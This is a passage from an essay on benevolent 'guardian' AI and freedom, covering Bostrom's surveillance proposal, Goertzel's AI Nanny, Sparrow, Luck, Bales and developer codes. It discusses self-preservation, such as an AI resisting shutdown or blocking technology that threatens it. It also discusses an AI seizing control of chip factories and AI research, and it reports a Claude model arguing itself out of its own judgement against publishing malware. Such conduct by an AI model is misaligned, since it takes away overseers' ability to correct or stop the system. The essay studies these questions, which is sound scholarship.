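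Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. A government could close physics departments, but students would wonder why and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Sooner or later people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen. In the optimistic version of this history, people give up glass and electricity, and the police raid homes and execute anyone who has forbidden materials.

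According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He describes three features of today's world that make it vulnerable:

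- The police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- Countries have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's case for watching nearly everyone applies mainly to technologies that let a few people cause mass destruction with ordinary materials. Surveillance would help less with other black balls. If a new weapon gave a huge advantage to whichever country struck first, the danger would come from governments, and watching citizens wouldn't remove it. If millions of people each did a little damage to the climate, the authorities could punish polluters afterwards. Another technology might cause a disaster that nobody intended.

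Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology and couldn't be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Reducing their number would help surprisingly little, because nobody knows whether it would take one person or thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of dangerous people prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any of five tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, halving has about a 6% chance of preventing disaster. Bostrom similarly estimates that it would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

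### The freedom tag

To show what sufficient surveillance might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways people could use such a system.

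Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. That would be about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. The $140 is a hypothetical price, and he doesn't predict when the tags would become that cheap. A superintelligence might not need human officers, and an advanced one could probably afford much closer monitoring.

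A cruder system could lock people up in advance. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Staying within that ratio would still require a very accurate test. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people and the test caught them all, it could wrongly pick out only 800,000 others, or one in 10,000. A test that was wrong about one person in 1,000 would wrongly pick out eight million.

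Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't say whether universal surveillance would be good overall. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life, and that people who thought they were always on the record might become bland and cautious. He also warns that a world government strong enough to handle the other dangers might fall under the control of a bad ideology, with no rival country left to show that something else worked better.

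Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball might not work either, since a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Governments could instead build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", though requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce the danger.

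### From governments to a guardian AI

In Bostrom's paper, governments do the monitoring, but a well-meaning superintelligence could act as both the police force and the world authority. An obvious candidate for a black ball would be another superintelligence, built by people, that didn't mean well. To prevent that, the first would want to control chip factories and AI research, as an indifferent superintelligence would for its own protection. People living under these restrictions might not be able to tell easily which kind of AI had imposed them.

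The argument justifies much less interference than Williamson's robots impose. Bostrom says it supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. It gives no reason to forbid dangerous sports. But a guardian that watched everyone to prevent mass murder would also see them take smaller risks, such as swimming, and only its own values would keep it from interfering.

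### A nanny for 200 years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes building an AI that would protect people from dangerous technology while they worked out how to create a far more powerful AI safely. He developed the idea in a 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, where he also considered a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. The Singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI improves so fast that people can no longer foresee the results.

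Goertzel calls the nanny only mildly superhuman, but he suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would give it these goals and limits:

- It should help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- It should stop anyone from developing technology that would threaten its ability to do its job.
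- It should be very reluctant to change its goals, or to increase its own intelligence quickly.
- It should be very reluctant to do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It should listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.
- It should hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argues that nobody can realistically halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that people will be less and less able to stop them. He also thinks an AI nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stayed friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent. He calls the idea "odious" but compares it to government, which he also considers unpleasant and necessary.

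Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the claim that a nanny would be easier. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, they suggested that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a friendly superintelligence. Limiting the nanny's ability to improve itself would avoid the problem of keeping its goals stable through huge changes. But the objection is still strong, because the nanny's makers would have to specify what counts as harm, how much liberty matters and when a majority would object, and the nanny would use its policing powers to enforce any mistake they made.

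Goertzel accepts that nobody could specify the nanny's goals precisely. It is supposed to listen to criticism, but he concedes it might misinterpret that instruction too. He replies only "Oops" to the worry that someone might discover a fatal flaw after switching it on. People might also try to build in a secret override. He thinks an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely.

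Goertzel is less convincing when he answers Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek power. He says the argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to an AI competing with others of similar strength, whereas the nanny would have no equals. But Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist shutdown with or without competitors. The nanny's goals even include a version of this behaviour, which is to block any technology that could stop it from doing its job.

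At the end, the nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people. If nobody had learned how to build a safe one by then, Goertzel suggests running the nanny for another couple of centuries. If people learned how after 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180. He doesn't consider this a great hardship, since the nanny would keep them alive and comfortable.

### Is a kind master still a master?

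Sparrow thinks this reassurance misses the point. His argument draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that treats freedom as the absence of a master. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's version, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them.

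A democratic government often interferes with its citizens, for example by taxing them, but they can still be free if they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Sparrow says power must be "hostage to reason", so a ruler who listens to objections but could safely ignore them is still a master. A friendly superintelligence might consult people about everything, but they couldn't stop it if it changed its mind. Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people would instead try to please the AI, as dogs try to please their owners.

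Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, because people would still depend on what it wanted. For him, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Trying to do so by fixing its motives could also lock in a mistaken idea of what people's interests were. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that they should see this as a threat.

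Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses the example of a flight to explain why this matters so much. Most people board planes despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds. If the best people can hope for from a superintelligence is life as a pet, and that life is bad, they have a similar reason not to build one. But Luck also quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who liked the idea of people living as family pets that somebody always looks after.

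Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being, whose perfect goodness follows from these qualities. People couldn't overthrow such a God or meet God as an equal, however kindly God treated them. If people shouldn't want anything to exist that could dominate them, they shouldn't want God to exist. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument.

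Luck also questions Sparrow's doubt that a machine with fixed limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. Most people can't form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent.

The comparison with God is a serious objection to the claim that domination is always bad enough to outweigh everything else. It doesn't work against someone who is content to say that they wouldn't want God to exist. It is also less useful for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because Swinburne's God is good by definition, while developers would have to make an AI good and might fail without noticing.

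In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) describe Luck's positive view as holding that a benevolent AI might rightly dominate people, allowing them only as much freedom as they need. They consider this highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if people don't. One difficulty is that somebody has to decide how much freedom people need, and Williamson's robots could sincerely claim to allow exactly that amount.

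### What people would lose

A guardian could take several kinds of power from people, and losing one doesn't always mean losing the others. Bales distinguishes three in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of their ability to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

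Bales doesn't count all power over people as disempowerment. A basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but the players agree to this and benefit from it. People might similarly consent to a guardian. But a player can leave the team, while Goertzel's nanny would stay for up to 200 years even if people regretted their choice.

Bales mainly discusses AIs that don't care about human flourishing, but the same distinctions are useful for AI guardians that do. The table applies them to the cases above.

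| Guardian | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson's robots | Yes, constantly | Yes, because they forbid most of what makes life worthwhile | Yes |
| Freedom tags under a government that citizens can remove | Not while citizens can still remove it | Probably little, unless officials abuse the system | No |
| Goertzel's nanny | Yes, unless people can really overrule it | Probably not, since it should end disease and shortages | Largely, and perhaps for good |
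| A kind superintelligence that never interferes | In Sparrow's sense, because it could interfere | No | Not while people still make the decisions |

Sparrow and Luck disagree most directly about the case in the last row. Someone who thinks freedom is only the absence of actual interference would see nothing wrong with it, while Sparrow would still call it slavery. Williamson's robots are bad on either view.

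Bales mostly leaves open which kinds of disempowerment are bad and whether some might be desirable. He notes only that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic control. He also points out that several AIs might build institutions that limited their own power over people. That could partly answer Sparrow, but people would depend on the AIs to maintain the institutions.

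### The rules developers have written

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. THE Journal reported that month that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

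In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The constitution's absolute prohibitions limit what Claude itself may do, but don't order it to prevent the same acts by others. Claude must never help make a biological weapon, for example, but the rule doesn't require it to use whatever means work to stop everyone else from making one. Williamson's robots, by contrast, were ordered to guard people from harm, which gave them a reason to control everybody.

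Both companies' rules would keep something like the check on power that Sparrow demands, at least while people can enforce it. A superintelligence might obey such rules only because it chose to, and people would then still depend on its goodwill. Training might also fail to make a system follow the rules reliably, as when Claude Mythos 5 argued itself out of its own judgement that publishing malicious software would be wrong. Anthropic ties the priority on oversight to the current period of AI development, which leaves open how much power later systems should have.

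Human control over AI also doesn't guarantee that people will be free. An obedient AI that never resisted shutdown could still run a system of freedom tags if the government officials who controlled it ordered everyone else to wear them.
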